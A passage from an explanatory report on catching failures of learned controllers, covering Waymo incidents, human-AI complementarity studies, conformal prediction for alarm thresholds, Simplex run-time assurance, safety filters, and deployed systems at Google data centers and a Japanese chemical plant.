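### Failures in situations that people find easy

Learned controllers also fail in situations where people rarely would. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) lists Waymo cars' collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

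If such failures led to handovers, they would make the average handover easier. Suppose that 1,000 of the 95,000 easy situations contain something that confuses the network, such as a chain across a driveway, and that the controller fails in 20% of those 1,000. This adds about 200 handovers, and the person fails in only two of them. The person's failure rate after handovers falls from 14% to about 9%.

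However, this benefit depends on an alarm. Drivers have little reason to watch closely as the car approaches a chain they can see clearly. If the failures triggered no alarm and nobody noticed them in time, all 200 would go unprevented, about five times as many as in the original example.

These failures should be easier to fix than failures in situations that people can't handle either. Almost anyone can say what the car should have done, so developers can label examples and write tests. Waymo knew of 16 collisions with gates, chains and other barriers between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused injuries. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company began a software update in November 2024 and finished installing it across the fleet by the end of December. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed its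 investigation in July 2025, citing the recall for this update as one reason.

Developers may not manage to fix an error even when they know what the car should have done. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then drove past them. Waymo said it finished updating the affected cars in November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after that, and that NHTSA is reviewing whether the update was adequate.

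### Sending an AI's doubtful cases to people

Researchers can measure directly whether people do better than an AI system on the cases that are hard for it. In two recent studies, people and an AI system answered the same questions, and the researchers then used the people's answers where the AI's confidence was low.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how well AI and people judge whether sentences are factually accurate, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. This score was 62% or lower for 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's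 for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

Selection did appear in these results, since people's error rate rose from 19% on all sentences to 29% on the 280 that the AI found doubtful. But the AI's error rate rose from 12% to 40%, so it was still worth asking people. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. A later round with more practiced raters used the same threshold and reached 90.3%.

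*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain also led, tested the idea on eight sets of questions, including expert-level science, long reading passages and conversations in which the participant had to spot deception. Here the AI was much better than people overall, and it stayed ahead on the questions where it was least confident.

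| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all questions | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all questions (majority vote) | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence questions | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, low-confidence questions | 71.3% | 28.4% |
| Best combination without AI assistance | 89.3% | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points in the second study is too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have added 8.9 points to the AI's accuracy. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than guessing for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A failure monitor with the same weakness would hand over many situations where the person is no help and keep many where the person could have prevented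 harm.

Participants in both studies were members of the public recruited online. Experts might do better, particularly on the science questions. Xu and colleagues also used only one model, GPT-5-mini.

What people see when they take over can also affect their accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing raters the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Also showing them the AI's verdict and reasoning made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. For the more practiced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence reduced their accuracy. A takeover display that gives the controller's diagnosis might mislead an operator in the same way, although these experiments did not test that.

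### How far the rating results apply to control

Rating a sentence is easier than taking over a machine in several ways. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters completed about 25 sentences an hour, or more than two minutes for each. The sentence did not change while they thought about it, and no controller had been compensating for a growing fault before they started. The 80.6% figure comes from combining several people's answers, but a car usually has one driver, and individual raters averaged 75.1%. However, pilots and grid operators have far more training for their work than these raters had.

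The studies therefore give useful evidence about selection but almost none about masking or sudden takeovers. Their percentages do not predict how often a driver or pilot would succeed.

The closest parallel in control is a vehicle that can stop and ask a question. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes one such case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. In daylight and clear weather, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt in a crash, and the investigators have not yet determined the cause. The case shows that a person can get a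 seemingly easy question wrong even when the car is standing still, though a single case cannot show how often remote workers make such mistakes.

Stopping is still valuable because it removes much of the time pressure. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, and recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a person or an automatic system must keep it stable. For failures that develop within seconds and give no warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. She argued that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

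## Failure warnings with a statistical guarantee from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a failure monitor's alarm threshold from recorded runs, where a run is one trip, flight or task. It guarantees an upper limit on either false alarms or misses, and the guarantee does not depend on how the controller or the monitor works. The only major assumption is that new runs resemble the recorded ones. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method in the early 2000s.

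### How to set the threshold

Statisticians mostly use conformal prediction to put a margin of error around a forecast, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, but the same calculation works for alarms. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the engineer reserves a calibration set of runs that neither the controller nor the monitor trained on. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a score that gives one number per run, with higher numbers meaning more cause for concern.
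2. Compute the score for each of the n runs in the calibration set.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. On a new run, raise an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 successful runs and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, and four of the recorded runs have higher scores.

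The proof takes only a few lines, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out in full. Suppose the next run is also a success, and add its score to the other 99. Assume that the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, if we ignore ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. In general:

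P(no alarm) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent because each card dealt changes what can come next. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) identifies exchangeability as the fundamental property the method needs.

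The guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one. If the score were a random number, the monitor would still raise false alarms on only 5% of successful runs, but it would also catch only 5% of failures. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

### Limiting false alarms or limiting misses

The example above calibrated on successful runs. An engineer can also calibrate on failures, and the two resulting guarantees are easy to confuse because both might be called a "95% guarantee".

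| | Calibrated on successful runs | Calibrated on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee at α = 0.05 | At most 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm | At most 5% of failures happen without an alarm |
| No guarantee about | How many failures the monitor catches | How many false alarms it raises |
| Fewest recorded runs needed | 19 successes | 19 failures |

To limit misses, the engineer sets the threshold low enough that most failures score above it. With 19 recorded failures, the threshold for a 5% miss rate is the lowest of their scores. A new failure is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks, so it has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of scoring below all the others and being missed. With 18 failures, the best possible limit is 1 in 19, or 5.3%. Guaranteeing 5% would then require raising some alarms regardless of the score.

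Collecting nineteen failures may still take a long time. A controller that fails once in 1,000 runs needs about 19,000 runs to produce them, and people must let the failures happen, so most will have to come from simulators or test tracks. Many robot monitors are therefore calibrated only on successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and explains that a guarantee about catching failures would require failure data.

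Engineers who have recorded only a few failures can also use data from successful runs. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrated a warning system for a quadcopter on 25 unsafe flight paths. With 25 examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Adding safe flight paths reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

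The 5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. A set of 19 independent failures might by chance contain only high-scoring ones, which would put the threshold too high. The true miss rate exceeds 10% whenever none of the 19 comes from the lowest-scoring tenth of failures, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. To be 95% sure that a particular monitor misses at most 5% of failures, the engineer needs at least 59 recorded failures, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For a 10% error rate, Angelopoulos and Bates find that 1,000 calibration runs usually keep the true rate between 8% and 12%.

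To make late alarms count as misses, the engineer can compute each failure's score only from data recorded while an alarm would still be useful, such as up to four seconds before a crash. The 5% limit then applies to failures without an alarm in time. But scores from earlier in a run usually separate failures from successes less well, so this tends to increase false alarms.

### A test on driving and grasping

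In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao and colleagues calibrated a driver warning system on unsafe situations. An existing neural network, Trajectron++, predicted where other road users would go. The score was the predicted distance to them, adjusted so that those in the car's direction of travel counted as closer. A situation was unsafe if the actual distance, adjusted in the same way, fell below a set limit.

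The researchers used two datasets of real driving. nuScenes has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and a dataset from the company Lyft has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. Because paths within a scene are related, the researchers took one path at random from each scene. They calibrated on 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft, and repeated each experiment 100 times with random splits of the data. The average miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit in all the experiments. On nuScenes, well under 1% of safe situations triggered an alarm.

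These results are less impressive than they sound. The nuScenes calibration set had 105 scenes, so roughly half to two-thirds counted as unsafe. The label must have covered much more than near-crashes, and rare, sudden dangers might be much harder to predict. The researchers also shuffled all the data before splitting them, which makes the calibration and test examples exchangeable by construction. The experiment therefore confirms the mathematics and shows that the false alarm rate can be low, but it does not test whether the limit would hold in another city or season.

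A second experiment used a network that estimates whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. With the limit on misses set at 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With the limit at 10%, it missed 10% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 4% of successful ones. When the researchers replaced the network's estimate with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

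Luo and colleagues also proved that too few recorded failures make false alarms unavoidable. If a system uses only the order of the scores and misses at most a fraction α of failures, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)α, where n is the number of recorded failures. With nine recorded failures and a 5% limit on misses, at least half of all successful runs would trigger an alarm. The researchers suggest collecting about 1.5 times the minimum needed for this bound to reach zero, or about 30 failures for a 5% limit.

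The guarantee covers each failure separately, so many misses could still happen at once. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to individual drivers, who rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. A storm could make the monitors in hundreds of cars miss failures on the same afternoon, even if the long-run average miss rate stayed at 5%. Luo and colleagues found that the miss rate varied little between random splits of their data. But random splits spread the failures from any bad afternoon across the calibration and test sets, so this is weak evidence about whether misses would cluster in a fleet.

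### Alarms over a whole run

A monitor usually computes a new score many times during a run. A power grid monitor that checks its score every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. With a 5% false alarm rate per check, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day on average. Some would come in clusters, because conditions change little in five minutes, but operators would still have many to answer.

The engineer can avoid this by treating the whole day as one run and using its highest score. If the calibration set contains 99 failure-free days, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 daily maximums, and at most 5% of failure-free days will have any false alarms.

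A single threshold works poorly if the score normally changes during a run. A robot's score may rise each time it grips something, for example, and a threshold high enough to allow for this may miss trouble when the score is normally low. A conformal band is a threshold that varies over time to follow the score's usual pattern. The engineer uses some of the calibration runs to estimate the average score at each moment, then finds the largest amount by which each remaining run rises above that average. This again gives one number per run, so the same proof applies. Engineers often also widen the band at moments when successful runs vary more.

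A simpler method sets the threshold at each step to the 95th percentile of the scores from successful runs at that step. This limits false alarms at each step but not over the whole run. Römer and colleagues compared all three methods on five robot tasks, averaging the results over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Limits false alarms over the whole run? | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught |
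|---|---|---|---|
| One constant value | Yes | 13% | 59% |
| Conformal band | Yes | 16% | 72% |
| Separate value for each moment | No | 35% | 91% |

Even the first two methods raised more false alarms than their targets allowed. The test runs included successes under altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, which the guarantee does not cover. Two of the tasks also had only 10 calibration runs each, too few to guarantee a false-alarm limit below 9%. The separate thresholds caught the most failures, and robot researchers still use them. For example, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tests both separate thresholds and conformal bands.

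### Why most alarms are false

A limit on false alarms does not stop them from outnumbering true ones when failures are rare. If a controller fails once in 1,000 runs, a monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful runs will raise about 50 false alarms for every 0.9 true ones, or about 55 to one. In general:

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − p) × f / (p × c)

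Here p is the share of runs that fail, f is the false alarm rate on successful runs, and c is the share of failures that the monitor catches, assumed to be 90% in the table.

| Share of runs that fail | False alarms per true alarm, f = 5% | False alarms per true alarm, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 555 | 11 |

This problem tends to be hard to see in laboratory tests because the robots fail so often. One policy that Liu and colleagues monitored failed in 46% of its runs. For that policy, a monitor with the same 5% and 90% rates would raise about 16 true alarms for every false one.

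An engineer can limit the false alarm rate to a much lower value, such as 0.1%, which requires at least 999 successful runs for calibration. These are usually easy to collect. However, the higher threshold will also catch fewer failures, so the right-hand column is optimistic unless the score separates failures from successes very well, since no calibration method can make up for a poor score.

How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on what each alarm triggers. Fifty-five false alarms for each true one might be tolerable if the car only slows down slightly, but not if a person has to stop what they are doing and take control each time.

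### When the guarantee fails

The main objection to conformal guarantees is that they hold on average over conditions like those in the calibration set. They may not hold in unusual conditions, when operators most need a warning.

A monitor can meet its average limit on misses and still miss every failure in one group of runs. Suppose 95% of a car's failures happen on dry roads and 5% in heavy rain. A monitor that catches every failure on dry roads and none in the rain meets a 5% limit on misses. The engineer can prevent this by calibrating separately for each group, but each group then needs at least 19 failures of its own, so twenty groups need at least 380. Separate calibration also works only for groups that somebody has thought to define. Angelopoulos and Bates note that a guarantee for every possible input is impossible in general.

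When conditions change after calibration, runs are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee can fail even on average. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with forecasts from Australian electricity data. Over a substantial stretch of time, the 90% prediction intervals contained the true value far less than 90% of the time.

The effect of a change on a monitor depends on how it shifts the scores. If snow raises them, a monitor calibrated on successful runs will exceed its limit on false alarms. This may be acceptable, since an unfamiliar condition is a reason for caution. A new kind of failure that produces low scores is more dangerous. For example, the car that mistook an ambulance for a large white car would be confident in its mistake. A monitor based on that confidence could miss every such failure, even if it had stayed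 within its 5% limit on missed failures in the calibration set.

Retraining the controller also breaks the guarantee, because the recorded runs came from the old one. Luo and colleagues reply that collecting a new calibration set is not prohibitively difficult, since about 50 unsafe examples are enough. That is reasonable when unsafe situations are as common as in their study. But a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs would need about 50,000 runs to produce 50 new failures, and operators would have no valid guarantee in the meantime.

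### Weighting the recorded runs

When conditions change, an engineer can give more weight to the calibration runs that best match the new conditions. Suppose rain fell in 10% of the calibration runs but now falls in 40% of runs. The engineer multiplies the weight of each rainy calibration run by four and the weight of each dry one by two-thirds, then sets the threshold using the weighted scores. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 and proved that it restores the guarantee.

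As Barber and colleagues point out, the proof assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, not what tends to happen for a given input. The engineer also has to know how the mix has changed, which is difficult when the input is a camera image. If no calibration run had snow, the engineer has no snowy runs to give more weight to.

Barber and colleagues' own method uses weights that the engineer fixes in advance, usually giving more to recent runs. It works with unknown changes, and they proved a limit on how much the guarantee can weaken. For independent runs, Angelopoulos and Bates write the result as:

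error rate ≤ α + 2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of run i, between 0 and 1. The distance dᵢ measures how much conditions have changed since that run, from 0 for no change to 1 for conditions with nothing in common. Suppose that 50 of the 99 calibration runs are old, with a distance of 0.2, and the other 49 match current conditions exactly. With equal weights, the 5% limit could rise to 25%. If the engineer reduces the weight of each old run to 0.1, the limit could rise only to about 8.6%.

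Nobody knows these distances exactly, so the engineer has to guess how fast conditions are changing. The method suits gradual changes, such as machine wear or the change of seasons. It helps little just after a sudden change, when even the most recent runs came from the old conditions.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every result instead of estimating what has changed. The method starts from the target error rate α and updates a working value αₜ:

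αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last result was an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. For a monitor that limits false alarms, each false alarm lowers αₜ, which raises the threshold. Each successful run without an alarm lowers the threshold slightly.

This method guarantees the long-run error rate without assuming anything about the data. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks and chose to show four for which a fixed setting clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to its target for all 12.

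The average error rate can take a long time to approach the target, though. After T results, it can still differ from the target by up to (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ), where α₁ is the starting value and γ is the step size. With a 5% target and the researchers' step size of 0.005, this is 19 percentage points after 1,000 results and 1.9 points after 10,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as a weaker one that holds only on average over the stream of data. Nearly every alarm in a given week could be false, as long as lower error rates in other weeks offset it.

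A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the threshold swing more widely, which could be a serious problem for a failure monitor. If αₜ starts at 5% and the step size is 0.005, 11 false alarms in a row would push αₜ below zero. The monitor would then raise no alarms for about nine runs, whatever the score. If a sudden change in conditions had caused the false alarms, the monitor would stop raising alarms just after that change.

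The method also requires knowing whether each result was an error, and usually nobody can tell after a person has taken over. Limiting misses is harder still, because only failures provide the relevant results. At one failure per 1,000 runs, collecting 10,000 such results would take 10 million runs.

### Deciding when to ask a person

Some recent methods try to solve the feedback problem by asking a person for the right answer. These methods are better suited to a vehicle that can stop and ask a remote worker than to one whose driver has to take over within seconds.

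*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either outputs a set of possible labels, which should include the correct one, or requests the correct label. It gets no feedback on the sets it outputs. The system makes its requests at random and uses the labels it receives to estimate how well every candidate threshold would have done, including those it did not use. Over T cases, it requests the label for a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 100 in 1,000 cases or 10,000 in a million.

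The system is guaranteed to give a correct set in at least a minimum share of all cases, and that minimum approaches the engineer's chosen level as the number of cases grows. With 11 candidate thresholds, the researchers' formula allows the share to fall below the chosen level by up to about 41 percentage points over 1,000 cases and about 4 points over a million. They also proved that choosing more cleverly when to ask cannot improve the guarantee in the worst case, though it may help when the cases follow a pattern.

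The cases may change in any way, but their sequence must not depend on what the system does. A controller breaks this condition because its steering affects what its camera sees next. A system that judges separate images or text messages comes much closer to meeting it.

With other methods, the robot asks a person about difficult cases. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robot uses conformal prediction to decide whether to act, ask its user a question or learn something new. The researchers calibrate on whole sequences of steps because the steps depend on one another. They still assume the calibration data come from the same conditions the robot will work in.

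*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, a system that learns from the answers people give it. Learning changes the model, which would normally invalidate the calibration. CARE corrects for this by weighting past questions according to how likely it was to ask them. This limits the error rate at every point in time, not just in the long run. In tests on collision detection, hate speech, safe use of tools by robots and workplace hazards, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer answers from people than the methods it was compared with. On the workplace videos, with a 5% error limit, it sent 21.7% of cases to a person, compared with 57.1% for a method that calibrated the AI's confidence without learning from the answers.

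CARE assumes that every case comes independently from the same unchanging distribution, so its guarantee does not cover a change in the weather or a new kind of road user. It also limits only the average error rate over all cases, although in the collision tests the rate stayed below the target in all six groups of traffic situations that the researchers examined. CARE also assumes that the person is always right, and the experiments used the correct labels from each dataset in place of human answers. The remote worker in Austin wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals; CARE would have treated that answer as correct and learned from it.

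## Limits enforced from outside the controller

A conformal guarantee lapses when developers retrain the controller. In an older method, called run-time assurance, engineers write down limits for the machine itself, such as the highest safe level in a tank, and add a second controller that takes over shortly before the machine would break one of them. They don't need a record of the learned controller's failures or try to find its implicit envelope.

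### How a Simplex system works

The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. Its main controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, normally runs the machine. A backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module repeatedly checks the machine's state and switches to the backup if the machine might otherwise leave the safe region before the next check.

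Safety then depends on the backup and the decision module. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that a more complex main controller does not make the safety proof harder, and that developers need not repeat the proof after changing that controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making the controller fully verifiable.

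The decision module cannot wait until the machine reaches a limit. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, as Hobbs and colleagues note, but it can no longer stop in time. The module has to keep the machine inside the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup can still keep the machine within its limits from then on. For a car that brakes at a rate a and is a distance d from a wall, the highest recoverable speed is:

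v = √(2ad)

In the earlier roadworks example, the car would reach this limit 75 meters before the roadworks.

The main controller can also be a person. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the unconscious pilot did not respond to the cockpit's pull-up warning or the instructor's three radio calls. The system leveled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

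### Finding the latest safe moment to switch

Suppose a learned controller sets the flow into a tank that overflows at 4 meters. The tank has a floor area of 10 square meters, and the fully open inlet valve admits 0.1 cubic meters per second, which raises the level by 1 centimeter per second. The backup closes the valve, which takes 60 seconds from fully open. The outlet might be blocked, so the engineer assumes that nothing drains.

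As the valve closes from fully open, the inflow averages half its maximum for 60 seconds. This adds 3 cubic meters, or 30 centimeters of level. At full inflow, the backup can therefore prevent an overflow only if the level is no higher than 3.70 meters. In general, a state is recoverable if:

L + q² / (2rA) ≤ 4

Here L is the level in meters, q is the inflow, A is the floor area and r is how fast closing the valve reduces the inflow. The rise grows with the square of the inflow, so halving the inflow cuts the rise from 30 centimeters to 7.5.

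If the decision module checks the tank every 10 seconds, it must also allow for the worst thing the learned controller could do before the next check, which is to open the valve as fast as possible. In the table, the valve is assumed to open as fast as it closes, and levels are rounded down to the nearest centimeter.

| Inflow at the time of the check | Highest recoverable level | Level at which to switch |
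|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.70 m | 3.60 m |
| Half | 3.92 m | 3.80 m |
| Quarter | 3.98 m | 3.91 m |

If the gauge might read 5 centimeters too low, every switching level has to come down by another 5 centimeters.

The guarantee depends on these figures being accurate. If the valve has become sticky and takes 90 seconds to close, the level rises 45 centimeters after a switch at full inflow. The level may already have reached 3.70 meters by the check that triggers the switch, so the tank can overflow even though the decision module worked as designed.

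Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, or have the decision module simulate the backup's response at every check. Hobbs and colleagues explain that advance calculation is very hard for complicated machines and may find only a small part of the true set, so the system switches earlier than necessary. Simulation handles changing conditions better, but its forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions.

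The backup also has to bring the machine into a state where it can safely remain. A car can stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to fly in circles.

### Using a person as the backup

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard for run-time assurance, allows a person to act as the backup. Relying on a person makes the recoverable set much smaller. If an operator needs two minutes to notice an alarm, diagnose the problem and start closing the valve, the level rises 1.2 meters at full inflow before the valve starts to close, so the alarm must sound at 2.40 meters instead of 3.60. If the tank normally runs at 2.5 meters, the alarm would sound every time the controller opened the valve fully.

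The standard also requires designers to ensure that the backup is available when the monitor selects it. This is easier when the backup is an automatic valve than when it is a driver, who may be looking at a phone.

Engineers can combine an alarm with an automatic backup. An alarm at 3 meters would give the operator 60 seconds at full inflow to correct the cause, and the backup would close the valve if the operator did not. Engineers can calculate this lead time from the physics of the tank, without estimating how confident or competent the learned controller is.

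### Safety filters

A safety filter adjusts the controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. Engineers often build one from a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter changes a command only if the command would break this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing and α is a positive constant. The machine may approach the edge quickly while it is far away and h is large, but it may not go past the edge, where h is zero.

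In the tank, let h be the gap between the level and 4 meters, and let α be 0.01 per second. The level may then rise by at most 1% of the remaining gap each second. At 3 meters, this allows a rise of 1 centimeter per second, which is the rate at full inflow. At 3.5 meters it allows half the full inflow, and at 3.9 meters a tenth. The learned controller keeps setting the inflow throughout, and the filter leaves any inflow below the limit unchanged.

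However, this filter starts to restrict the controller at 3 meters, while the switching design does not restrict it until 3.60 meters. A larger α would delay the restriction, but if α were above about 0.017, the valve could not close fast enough.

According to *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026), safety filters have rapidly become popular for controllers that learn by imitation or by trial and error. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a filter that enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and location on an F-16. The filter kept the aircraft safe throughout the tests and made only minimal changes to the pilot's unsafe commands. This is good evidence that filters can work on a fast, real machine, though the F-16 was flown by a human pilot rather than a neural network.

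A filter can hide a controller's deterioration by correcting its actions, but those corrections are also a useful warning sign. If the filter has been reducing the inflow for several minutes, an operator should probably find out why.

### Monitoring the declared envelope

A declared envelope usually covers the machine's surroundings as well as its own state. A monitor can check measurable conditions, such as a car's map position or its rain sensor reading, against the envelope. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that ISO 21448 emphasizes detecting when a system has left its operational design domain and then triggering a safe fallback.

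The backup often needs a wider envelope than the main controller. A car's declared envelope may exclude heavy rain, but a rain sensor can detect the rain only once it is falling, so the backup must be able to pull over in it. ASTM's definition of coverage similarly includes only conditions where a monitor can detect trouble and a backup can handle it. Designers must work out this coverage and ensure that the run-time assurance system is used only within it.

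Such a monitor would still raise no alarm on the motorway with two sets of lane markings.

### Data center cooling at Google

Google's data centers are an early industrial example. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators applied by hand. Gamble and Gao reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that a new version was controlling the cooling directly.

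Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect future energy use, and the system chose the actions that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It then checked the chosen actions against limits set by the operators, and the data center's local control system checked them again against its own limits before carrying them out.

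If the AI system broke a safety constraint, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could switch from AI control back to the existing rules at any time. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

The confidence check relies on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, so it could miss a confident error, such as mistaking an ambulance for a large white car. The local limits would still apply in that case. The design is sensible, but Gamble and Gao do not report how often any of the safeguards intervened, so it is unclear how much each one contributed to safety.

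Reported savings were about 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, compared with performance before AI control. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that an earlier claim that Google's recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40% drew criticism over peer review and reproducibility. It also cites savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller in another production data center.

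DeepMind and Google later ran live trials at two other facilities with Trane, a building management company. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the system met comfort requirements about as often as Trane's existing controllers. It also explains that the system could guarantee limits on its own actions but only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within their limits. For example, an engineer can always cap a valve's opening, but keeping a room below a certain temperature requires a good model of the building.

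Most research on learned building control takes place in simulation. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes one of the few deployed systems, which controls heating and cooling valves and constrains the learned controller with built-in safety limits. The controller learns from new data every night. Fixed limits on valve positions would not need recalibrating after each update, as a conformal threshold would.

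### A chemical plant in Japan

The control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR tested a learned controller on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had been adjusting two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes because conventional automation could not keep the liquid level steady while making good use of waste heat. The controller trained on a simulation of the plant. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering by hand the ones they accepted.

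From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the learned controller ran the valves directly. Yokogawa (2022) says that the plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, remained in place and that staff had planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Steam use was 40% lower than under manual control.

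The system has now operated for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant from JSR. Sakura's account appears in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. Sakura said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". ENEOS Materials keeps the controller within rule-based limits, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control.

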